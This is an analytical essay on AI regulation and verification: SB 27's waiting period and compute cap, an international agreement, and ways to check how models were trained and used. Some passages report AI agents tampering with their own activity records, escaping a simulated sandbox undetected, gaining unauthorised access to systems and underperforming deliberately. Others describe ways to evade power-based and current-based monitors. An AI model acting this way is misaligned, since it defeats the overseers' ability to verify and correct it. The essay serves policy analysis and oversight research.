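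The waiting period excludes one job and permits almost all others, whereas a deployment scope normally permits only one. A hospital could use a new model for triage, billing and letters on the day of release, but the company that built the model could not use it to design an experiment for the next one.

The bill does not yet set the length of the wait. If it were 90 days, a company that finished a model on 1 June could sell it immediately but could not use it for frontier research until 30 August. If the company adjusted the weights on 1 August, the 90 days would start again for the adjusted version. Its researchers could still use an older model that had completed the wait. A company would therefore have a reason to freeze one copy of each model early and keep it for research, while continuing to update the copy it sells.

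The rule is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one more quickly. If the first new model took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten models would take just under 12 months. With a three-month wait between models, they would take about 39 months, because the waits stay the same length while the building time shrinks. The example exaggerates the effect, since people and older models would keep working during each wait. But it shows why Lifland and colleagues expect the waiting period to matter most once AI does nearly all the research.

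They expect the other rule, a cap on research computation, to slow progress sooner. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, counting computation and pay. The bill would limit the percentage of its computation that such a company could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents, but it leaves the percentage blank.

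Because the cap is a proportion, a company can do more research by using more computation for other things:

maximum research computation = c ÷ (1 − c) × all other computation

Here c is the cap as a fraction. If c is 0.4, a company can use two units of computation on research for every three it uses on customers and safety. A company that doubled its sales of general-purpose AI, and the computation needed to serve them, could also double its research. This rewards a company for putting its general models into as many products as possible, which is an odd incentive if the aim is to keep AI narrow. In *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an otherwise sympathetic commentator who posts as Roon has doubts about proportional caps.

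From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or require a minimum share of computation for safety. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computation. The reports would also detail what their models can do and include surveys of how much AI helps their staff.

SB 27 would not cover most narrow systems, because their developers rarely spend a billion dollars a year on frontier research and their models rarely need 10²⁵ FLOP. It probably wouldn't cover a weather model that did need that much compute either, if the courts read "foundation model" in the usual way. But the bill also leaves out small general models, so it doesn't favour narrow products over them.

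#### Ways around the waiting period

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could do its research with those models and ignore the wait. An exempt model could still be capable. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training methods have improved so quickly that a new model of that size may already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months. If research with small models also fell outside the computation cap, the bill would achieve even less. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

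Outsourcing is another gap, because the wait applies to the developer but not to its customers. A start-up could rent a new model on the day of release and use it for AI research, and that work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would reach the developer. The bill could prohibit a developer from buying or using such research, but the developer could still learn of the results through published papers and new employees. Banning customers from using the model this way would close more of the gap, but the developer would then have to identify AI research among millions of requests for programming help, and its filters would make errors.

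Independent verification of the monthly reports would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then. Each developer could also choose how to count operations and which chips to assign to research, so it could pick the combination that gave the lowest figure. Lifland and colleagues consider the definition of the waiting period sound but somewhat vague. The vagueness matters because much AI research consists of writing and fixing code. If an engineer asks a new model to speed up some software, that software might serve customers at first and later be used to train the next model.

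Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which has no criminal penalties. A court could order a company to stop a violation and could fine it, for each day, up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company spending many billions on research might accept as the price of a lead over its competitors. But a daily fine of even 0.1% of annual revenue would take more than a third of the company's revenue over a year.

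Lifland and colleagues still think the bill could, if things go very well, gain about a year for safety research and stronger laws. They also fear it could come too late, since they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks doing nothing is riskier. He expects critics to say that such rules protect big companies from competition, and answers that these rules would restrict only the big companies.

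The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so it would have to act very quickly to meet the April date. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws specifically about developing AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

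### An agreement between countries

A company that finds American rules too strict can train its models elsewhere. A draft international agreement from November 2025 addresses this with a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. People would keep access to current AI applications that are safe. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 would buy time for longer-lasting slowdowns such as this agreement.

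The agreement's main trigger is the scale of training, with limits set in FLOP. Rival governments can agree on total FLOP more easily than on a definition of generality or superintelligence, because both could count chips and neither would have to accept the other's view of what a model can do. The two governments do not trust each other, so verification is central to the draft.

It would also restrict dangerous AI research. Otherwise, a limit on training computation would weaken every year as training methods improved. But research limits are harder to define than a limit on computation, and harder to police, since a researcher can develop a new training method with a small number of chips. They could also hinder work on narrow AI. For example, pruning can turn a general model into a small one for Python, but Mistral also used it to make cheaper general models, so an inspector could not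 tell from the method alone which kind of model a laboratory was working on.

Narrow systems already in use could stay, and most new ones would need too little computation to exceed the limit. But a large narrow model, such as the Commission's hypothetical transcription model, could exceed it while a small general model stayed under. If the limit were strict, a government that wanted more large narrow models would need an exemption for single-domain training, and other governments would want proof that nobody was abusing it. A training specification could provide some of that proof.

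The agreement would bind governments, and each government would have to control the companies and laboratories in its territory. A company that broke the rules would face its own country's penalties, which might be severe in one country and light in another. If a government cheated, the rest of the coalition would have to respond with diplomatic or economic pressure, or something stronger.

### Four products under the four proposals

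The table applies each proposal to a fixed-input triage tool, the largest Comet model, a DNA model trained on viruses, and a triage assistant that runs on a leading general model of 2026. The entries are inferences from the proposals, and several depend on details that legislators have not settled.

| Product | Aguirre's plan | Sanders-Casar bill | SB 27 | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
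| Fixed-input triage tool | Safe harbour and light oversight | Legal | Not covered | Far too small to reach a training limit |
| Largest Comet | Probably the same, and far below a cap set near 2025 levels | Legal, since predicting medical events is not a listed trait | Not covered | Existing model stays; a successor depends on the threshold |
| DNA model trained on viruses | No strict liability for the combination, but Aguirre favours stricter rules for expert virology systems | Illegal if it helps people design biological weapons | Not covered below 10²⁵ FLOP | Depends on its training computation |
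| General model sold for triage | The product may escape strict liability because a nurse decides; the model faces caps and a higher tier | Illegal if the model can hack, whatever its instructions | Hospitals may use it at once; its developer must wait before using it for research | Existing model stays if the coalition considers it safe; a larger successor may not be allowed |

The proposals differ most on the general model sold for triage. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, its supplier would need a model with none of the listed traits, and a clinical-only model would be one of the safest choices. Under Aguirre's plan, the supplier could keep the general model and emphasise the nurse's control, though the model might become more expensive. SB 27 would give the supplier no reason to change anything.

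## Verifying how a system was trained, what it can do and what it is used for

The supplier of a triage assistant could claim that its developer trained the model only on coded hospital records, that the model can do nothing except triage, and that nurses use it only for triage. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, an insurer could use a model trained only on hospital records to set premiums, and a hospital could use a fully general model only for triage. Different parties also hold the evidence for each claim. The developer has the training records, anyone with the weights can test the model's abilities, and whoever runs the model has the logs of its use.

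### Re-running part of the training

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that they also keep the data, its order and the training settings. An inspector could then load one checkpoint, train it on the data the developer says came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the weights will not match exactly, but they should be close.

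Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint after each of 18 stretches. In some runs they imitated a dishonest developer by adding undeclared computer code to one stretch, which increased its data by 5%. When they re-ran that stretch without the code, the resulting weights were noticeably far from the saved ones.

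Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so an inspector has to choose which stretches to check. If the developer had added data to nine of the 18, re-running five at random would catch it with a probability of 98.5%. If it had added data to only one, the probability would be 28%. Choi and colleagues found a cheap clue to where to look, since extra data tends to cause an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints. They also used the fact that a model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text:

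memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on that example

This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used the example. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training. But the inspector can test only declared examples, so this check cannot find data added secretly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that even with re-running, their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training.

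That gap may not matter much for a rule about narrowness. A model that starts from random weights needs a great deal of text to learn a language, so an addition small enough to escape notice would probably not make a clinical model general. The gap would matter more if the developer had secretly started from a general model. Choi and colleagues guard against this by requiring the developer to calculate the starting weights and the data order from a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the data set. The inspector can repeat the calculation, so the developer cannot easily pass off a general model's weights as random ones.

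Re-running the training confirms which text the developer used but not whether a general model wrote it, so it cannot enforce a ban on teacher models. The hash method also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a serious gap for leading general models, whose developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

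Small models are much easier to check. The sample specification for the triage assistant allowed 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip could perform in about 17 minutes at full speed, so an inspector could re-run all of the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains models for a developer and signs a record of the data, the settings and the finished model. The prototype handles models that make predictions from tables or images, which would suit a triage tool with six inputs. The hospital could then compare the fingerprint of the model it received with the one in the record to confirm that they match.

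### Looking for undeclared training

An accurate record of one model does not show that the company has no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors would also have to account for all the computation in known data centres and look for hidden ones. It describes six sources of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. It says states could eventually use all six. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues think companies and governments will probably be able to evade the technical sources until researchers make substantial progress.

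Shavit's plan relies on the chips. Each chip would record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, and its owner would have to produce training records that explain every fingerprint. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips:

chance of finding evidence = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If 1% of the owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden training run, inspectors who visit 230 chips have a 90% chance of finding evidence. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to visit about 770 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a company with 100,000 chips. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, leaves evidence on fewer chips, so catching it would take about 24,300 visits.

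Power meters would be easier to install in existing data centres. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. By October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham had estimated them by simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs, and in small-scale tests the disguise increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%.

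The meter detects a rhythm, so other regular computing jobs can set it off. Power readings are also poor at measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden computation a reading could fail to rule out. The worst case on Nvidia A100 chips was 116% of the declared capacity, so the reading set almost no limit. The figure fell to 5.9% under the most favourable conditions, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. Even 5.9% would be 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP at a data centre that could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in the inspection period. That is about 40 times what the largest Comet model took to train, and nearly six times the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

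Inspectors could instead record a chip's electric current during permitted work and look for later departures from that pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use. But the method depends on the initial recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training entirely. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

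These methods would mostly help enforce a cap on large general models. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they note that small models, which are typically narrow, fall outside this range. Fine-tuning an existing general model can take very few chips, so it could also go undetected. California's SB 27 would not require independent checks until October 2028, which leaves some time to improve the methods.

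### Recognising narrow training without seeing the data

An unusually large amount of computation can make an inspector suspicious, but computation records do not reveal what was in the data.

A hospital has good reasons not to show an inspector its patients' records. Shavit suggests using a few offline computers that the developer and the inspector both trust. The developer loads the data, the inspector's program examines it, and only the program's answer leaves the computers. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a cryptographic alternative in which the developer splits the data between two companies so that neither can read it.

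For coded records, the inspector's program could simply compare every item with a list of permitted codes and count the mismatches. Doctors' notes would need a classifier, which would make mistakes. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may be able to verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data but not a rule about all of it, because a developer can break the stricter rule with very little computation.

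If the developer refuses to cooperate, an inspector can look for traces of the training data in the finished model. A language model left to write freely tends to produce each kind of text in roughly the proportion it trained on. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) found a correlation of 0.92 between the share of web content in models' free output and its share of their training data. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sorts this output by subject with a classifier and then corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. For example, a model might write only about medicine and law, and the classifier might mistake a fifth of the legal texts for medical ones. If the classifier labels 60% of the output as medical, the true share is 50%, because the other 10% is the mislabelled fifth of the legal half.

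Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models whose training data is public. With six broad categories, the estimated mix overlapped the true mix by 79% to 95%. The overlap fell to 62% to 66% with 17 categories, and was 30% with 87 programming languages.

Even 95% accuracy is too low to certify a narrow model. In a data set of 200 billion tokens, a 5% error could conceal 10 billion tokens of general text, which is more than Choi and colleagues used to train GPT-2. The method also assumes that the developer's list of categories in the training data is complete, which an inspector would want to check. A developer could also disguise a general model by fine-tuning it until it wrote freely only about medicine.

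If a supplier has fine-tuned a public model, an inspector can compare the weights before and after to estimate what kinds of data the supplier used. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, measured which kinds of example would push the original weights towards the final ones, and used this to estimate each category's share of the fine-tuning data. Their estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average for GPT-2 and 5 for BERT, another small language model, compared with 15 for guessing that all categories had equal shares. The comparison cannot show what the public model had learned before the supplier fine-tuned it.

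So an inspector can establish that training was narrow without reading the data, but only if the developer lets the inspector's program read it.

### Showing that an ability is missing

A tester can prove that a triage assistant is able to write phishing emails by getting it to write a convincing one, but a hundred failed attempts do not prove that it can't. The tester may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse. The model may need a tool that the tester did not provide, or it may be doing badly on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, but had no evidence at the time that they did so spontaneously. Models also increasingly recognise tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reporting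 on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test.

Testing more requests helps only up to a point. If a tester tries 300 randomly chosen requests and none succeeds, the true success rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1% (the usual 95% confidence limit is three divided by the number of attempts). That estimate may not hold for someone who wants to misuse the model, because they will not choose requests at random.

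A test that includes fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. The inspector briefly trains the model on a subject it is not supposed to know, then tests it again. Suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly, as O'Brien and colleagues found, while a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the beginning. The inspector therefore needs a comparison model of similar size that definitely lacks the knowledge. If the triage assistant passes a contract law exam after training on 500 examples and the comparison model needs 50,000, the assistant almost certainly had some legal knowledge already.

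To test whether training can bring back a removed ability, an inspector needs the weights or has to supervise while the developer does the training. Even then, a better training method or more data might bring back an ability that the test failed to restore, so the inspector can certify only that the ability did not return after a stated amount of effort.

A developer that wants to keep its weights secret could prove some test results cryptographically. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a hidden model predicts chosen texts. Creating the proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, counting only the operations the method covers. Very poor predictions of legal and literary texts would be some evidence that a supposedly clinical model is narrow. But the proof applies only to the model as tested, and the developer could have suppressed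 its ability to predict these texts just before the test.

#### What counts as an easy modification

An inspector applying the clause about easy modification in the early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill has to know who would modify the model and with what resources. Some changes take minutes or cost less than $100, but an organisation with enough data and chips could turn almost any model into a general one, if necessary by replacing all of its weights.

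A law could define easy modification by a fixed budget, such as $10,000 in computing and 10,000 training examples. But training gets cheaper every year, so a legal model could become illegal without anyone changing it. It might be better to compare the cost of adding an ability to an existing model with the cost of building the same ability from random weights. Modification could count as easy if it cost less than a tenth as much, for example. Both costs would fall over time, so the ratio should be more stable than a fixed budget, although the one-tenth threshold would still be arbitrary.

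### Observing how people use a system

The organisation that runs a model can log every request, answer and action. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes monitoring software that keeps a full record of what an agent does for compliance reviewers, and a shorter one that omits the actions the software blocked. Reviewers need the full record to see how often an agent tried to exceed its scope.

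Companies can search very large numbers of logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers transcripts from the company's own tests and training, not customers' conversations. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic later realised that it had left out a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. An inspector who examines only the logs that a company selects could miss an incident in the same way, even if the company is honest.

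Agents can also interfere with the evidence. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The same article describes an AISI test in which a monitor saw a model's actions but not its written reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to take part in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox, it succeeded without setting off the alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Suppliers should therefore store logs where the model cannot reach them, and inspectors should not treat a clean list of actions as proof that nothing happened.

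A hospital's logs contain patients' symptoms and diagnoses. An inspector who reads 1,000 conversations and finds ten that aren't about triage has needlessly read the other 990. The hospital could instead have a program label each request, then give the inspector only the totals and a few examples to read. But the program would make the same kinds of mistake as a scope filter, and the inspector could not check most of its labels without the text. Deleting logs quickly protects patients but destroys evidence that someone might need if a nurse reports misuse six months later.

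Incident reports are less intrusive because they cover only cases in which something went wrong. But somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to report it. Harmless use outside a system's intended scope, such as a nurse asking the triage assistant to write a birthday poem, is unlikely to be reported.

Evaluators who work inside a company could talk to its staff and ask for logs that the company did not select. Their value depends on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future, but a regulator would need evaluators who can see the original evidence and publish without the company's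 permission.

Checks on use that rely on the developer's logs stop working once the developer has published a model's weights. Shavit notes that people can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware, where the developer has no logs. To enforce limits on use, a government would have to monitor people's own computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable. A regulator can still check how the developer trained the model and what it can do, and can inspect the products that companies build on it. But the regulator cannot check what everyone else does with the weights, so limits on deployment scope are the weakest kind of limit for published models.

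### A narrow product seen from outside

A tester who can only use the finished product can learn very little about the system behind it, since all three triage assistants can show the nurse the same form and return the same kind of recommendation. Baker and colleagues argue that testing public products is not enough because a company may use its models in ways the public cannot see, it may recognise the tester and give special answers, and a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history.

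A tester can learn more if the form accepts free text. The tester could write that the patient is having a stroke if 17 × 23 is 391, and has a grazed knee if it is not. If the assistant reliably rates the patient as urgent when the equation is correct and as a minor case when it is wrong, it can do arithmetic. A model trained only on coded records could not read the question. Hundreds of similar questions about law, history and programming could reveal a general model behind the form, even though each answer is a single digit. Failing these questions would prove much less, because the supplier may have filtered out strange questions. The test is also impossible if the form has only tick boxes and numbers.

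### Types and quantities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry and medicine, and their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes.

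Inspectors can identify and weigh chemicals, though they cannot observe intentions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of most concern. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin, and must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year. Inspectors can then check whether a plant's equipment, stocks and records are consistent with making plastics, for example. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is not listed because so many industries use it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

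For AI, inspectors would need something to count. Copies of a model's weights are a poor choice, because someone can copy the weights without anything going missing from the inventory. Chips are easier to count, and Shavit proposes an international register of their owners. But the same chip can train a triage tool or a chatbot, so counting chips would not show which kind of system they were used to train.

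Computation is a better equivalent of weight. An inspector can compare the total FLOP of all declared work with what the chips could have done. That total doesn't show what kind of data was used, so the inspector would also have to count the training tokens in each subject, perhaps with a program on trusted computers. A regulator could then apply a test much like the Convention's by asking whether the types of data and the amount of computation are consistent with the declared purpose. A triage model trained on 320 million tokens of coded records with 10¹⁸ FLOP would pass, but one trained on trillions of tokens of web text with 10²⁵ FLOP would fail, even if its supplier sold it only to emergency departments.

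That test would exclude every triage assistant built on a large general model, if the regulator counted the parent model's training. Some advocates of narrow AI would welcome this. But the regulator would have to decide how much data and computation each purpose needs, and developers could always argue for more. A company could reasonably say that an assistant needs training on general text to understand what frightened patients say.

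Inspectors can also measure how much a system is used. If an emergency department sees 300 patients a day and the assistant processes about 1,000 tokens for each, it should process about 300,000 tokens a day. If the supplier bills the hospital for 50 million tokens a day, the hospital is probably using the assistant for something else. Inspectors can check this without reading any patient's record. They could detect that the billing department had started using the assistant, but not that one nurse had asked it for a phishing email.

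### Auditing the three triage assistants

Suppose an inspector audits all three versions of the triage assistant, and the suppliers cooperate. The inspector starts with the training of the clinical-only version, which follows the sample specification. A program on the hospital's own computers confirms that every item in the data is a permitted code. The inspector recalculates the random starting weights, re-runs the whole training in stretches, and checks that the final weights match those in the product. The inspector has little need to test for dormant abilities, because the model had no material to learn law or programming from, and can certify with some confidence that the model is narrow. The main remaining question is whether someone is using its risk estimates for another purpose, such as setting insurance premiums. Only the organisations that receive the estimates have evidence of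 that.

The supplier of the cut-down version has records of its own fine-tuning and unlearning, but another company trained the original model and may not share its records. The inspector therefore has to rely on tests that use fine-tuning to try to restore abilities in forbidden subjects such as hacking. The certificate can list the subjects tested and the amount of effort that failed to restore those abilities, but it cannot cover abilities that nobody thought to test.

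Because the model underlying the scoped version is already known to be general, the inspector can skip most of the training and ability checks and concentrate on use. The inspector tries to get around the instructions and filters, confirms that the software lets the assistant access only the current patient's record, compares the number of tokens with the number of patients, and reads a small sample of logs. If the supplier runs the model, the certificate can describe how the hospital used it during the audit. The certificate expires whenever the supplier changes the model, the instructions or the permissions. If the hospital runs published weights on its own computers, the inspector can examine the official installation but cannot tell whether an employee is running another copy at home.

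## Would such restrictions discourage general-purpose AI?

Even a limit that inspectors can verify is worth having only if it changes what developers build, and for the better. The case that it would do so has five premises:

1. Narrow systems can supply most of the benefits people want from AI.
2. Narrow systems are safer than general-purpose ones.
3. Restrictions would change what developers build.
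4. People will not assemble narrow systems into general agents.
5. The limits would hold across borders and over time.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Restrictions might still discourage general-purpose AI if narrow systems supplied few of its benefits, but not many voters would accept the loss. Good narrow alternatives would hardly matter if developers could dodge the restrictions or move abroad.

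### Can narrow systems supply most of the benefits?

Protein design is a useful test, because the field has strong specialised models and a laboratory can check the results. In the first of OpenAI's two laboratory experiments in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed new proteins with help from specialised models. It did more of the work itself in the second. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and that 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound their target. Of 272 fragments based on five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) could still bind. These rates are far above the 10.9% in the first experiment, but altering a protein that already binds is easier than inventing one. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 also correctly predicted how a small molecule such as a drug fits onto a protein (docking) about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the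 specialised model DiffDock-L.

Anthropic tried a different division of labour, giving two Claude models a list of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of instructions (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*). Claude researched each target, chose where on its surface a new protein should bind, and installed and ran open-source specialised models to design the proteins, returning 30 designs for each target. No person took part in any design decision. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound to their targets. For one protein, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. The 27% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 10.9%, because the targets and laboratory methods differed.

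In Anthropic's experiment, specialised models generated the proteins, and a general model saved biologists time by running them. A supporter of narrow AI can point out that a team of biologists could have done this instead. But the necessary expertise and labour are scarce. Shanehsazzadeh says such a project normally takes days of work and knowledge of the target, structural modelling and a fast-changing set of tools. Much of the benefit that people expect from AI comes from saving this kind of work.

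Aguirre thinks we already have enough experts. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he writes that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones exist and would gain enormously from powerful tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback, but argues that waiting would do much less harm than rushing. Humanity can still get any benefits unique to artificial general intelligence once someone knows how to build it safely, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

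How convincing this is depends on whose benefits count. Suppose a delay meant losing 2% of all the benefits AI would ever provide. It would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing all of them by more than two percentage points. But most of those benefits would go to people who are not yet born. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, including patients who would die during the delay, would consider the delay far more harmful.

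Aguirre's claim that we could have almost everything without artificial general intelligence is also about Tool AI, which includes some general systems. Without those systems, the claim becomes hard to defend. A patient who wants a hospital letter explained in Portuguese needs a system that can handle two languages and some medicine, and a small business may want one system to help with both contracts and spreadsheets.

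Companies' own specialised products often depend on general ones too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls Rosalind "purpose-built", but also a frontier reasoning model for research across biology, drug discovery and medicine. GPT-4b micro, the small protein model derived from GPT-4o, helped researchers increase the expression of certain stem-cell markers fifty-fold, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025). Both products are evidence that customers want specialised tools, but not that a developer could have made them without a general model.

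The premise therefore holds best for prediction and design tasks with plenty of data, such as predicting protein structure, forecasting weather and estimating risk from hospital records. It is weakest for jobs made up of many small, varied tasks in ordinary language, including a good deal of office work.

### Are narrow systems safer?

A system with fewer abilities has fewer ways to cause harm. Comet, for example, could not have joined the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

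But a single ability can be enough to make an AI system dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software designed potential medicines and normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. When they reversed the penalty, the software took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. Nobody made the molecules, and a molecule that is predicted to be toxic is not yet a working weapon. Still, the software was very narrow, and redirecting it towards weapons took very little effort.

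Narrow systems also cause accidents when people trust them too much, as drivers did with Tesla's Autosteer. Aguirre claims only that a tool is not inherently unsafe. He compares it to a chainsaw, and general superhuman AI to a pet tiger.

The usual reply is that regulators can control a dangerous tool by familiar means. The hazard of a program that designs toxic molecules is fairly obvious, so a government can license the program, restrict who has it, and monitor ingredient suppliers. OpenAI already offers Rosalind only to organisations it considers eligible. A general model's hazards are much harder to list in advance.

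Anthropic's protein experiment weakens this reply. Specialised design tools used to be of little use to people without specialist training, which gave the public some protection, but in this experiment Claude supplied the expertise. Shanehsazzadeh notes that every design model Claude used was open-source, which puts such projects within reach of any laboratory. The aim was to design proteins that bind to a target, which is a long way from making a weapon. Still, the danger of a narrow tool depends partly on how capable the general agents around it are, so a country with only narrow tools would get more safety from their narrowness than a country that also had general agents.

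Keeping AI narrow helps most against systems that escape people's control, since planning a break-in or deceiving an overseer takes many different skills. It helps least when people deliberately misuse a tool whose single skill is dangerous. A law that simply rewarded narrow systems would reward virus-design models along with triage tools, so it would need a separate rule for hazardous abilities.

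### Would developers build something else?

A general-purpose model is cheap to use in any one product because many products share the cost of training it. Roughly:

cost per product with a general model = F ÷ n + a + d

Here F is the cost of training the general model, n is the number of products that share it, a is the cost of adapting it to one product, and d is the cost of legal duties for each product. The alternative is to train a narrow model for each product, at a cost of N.

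Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train, 500 products share that cost, and adapting the model to each product costs another $500,000. A narrow model for one product costs $5 million. Without any legal duties, the general model costs $2.5 million per product, half as much as a narrow one. Duties would have to add more than $2.5 million to the cost of each product using the general model before suppliers had a reason to switch to narrow models.

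Duties that apply once to each model are a poor way to discourage general-purpose AI, because the supplier can spread the cost over many products. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are of this kind. If tests and documents cost $100 million and 500 products shared the bill, each would bear only $200,000. The cost of getting separate approval for every use is much harder to spread, because the supplier pays it in full each time.

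Restrictions can also reduce the number of products that share a general model. If fewer than about 220 shared it, narrow models would be cheaper even with no duties at all. A general model that loses customers in medicine and banking becomes more expensive for everyone else, which could drive more customers away. But this effect lasts only while someone still has to pay for the training. A supplier that downloads a free general model pays only the $500,000 for adaptation, and the law would have to add $4.5 million in costs per product to make it switch to a narrow one.

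There is good evidence that firms redesign products to stay outside a legal category. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had high computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government removed the data-rate test, and the rule then covered the A800. Subaru also raised the ground clearance of its Outback for the 2005 model year so that it would count as a light truck, a category with looser American fuel-economy rules.

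Firms can also withhold a product. In 2024 Meta kept its image-interpreting Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

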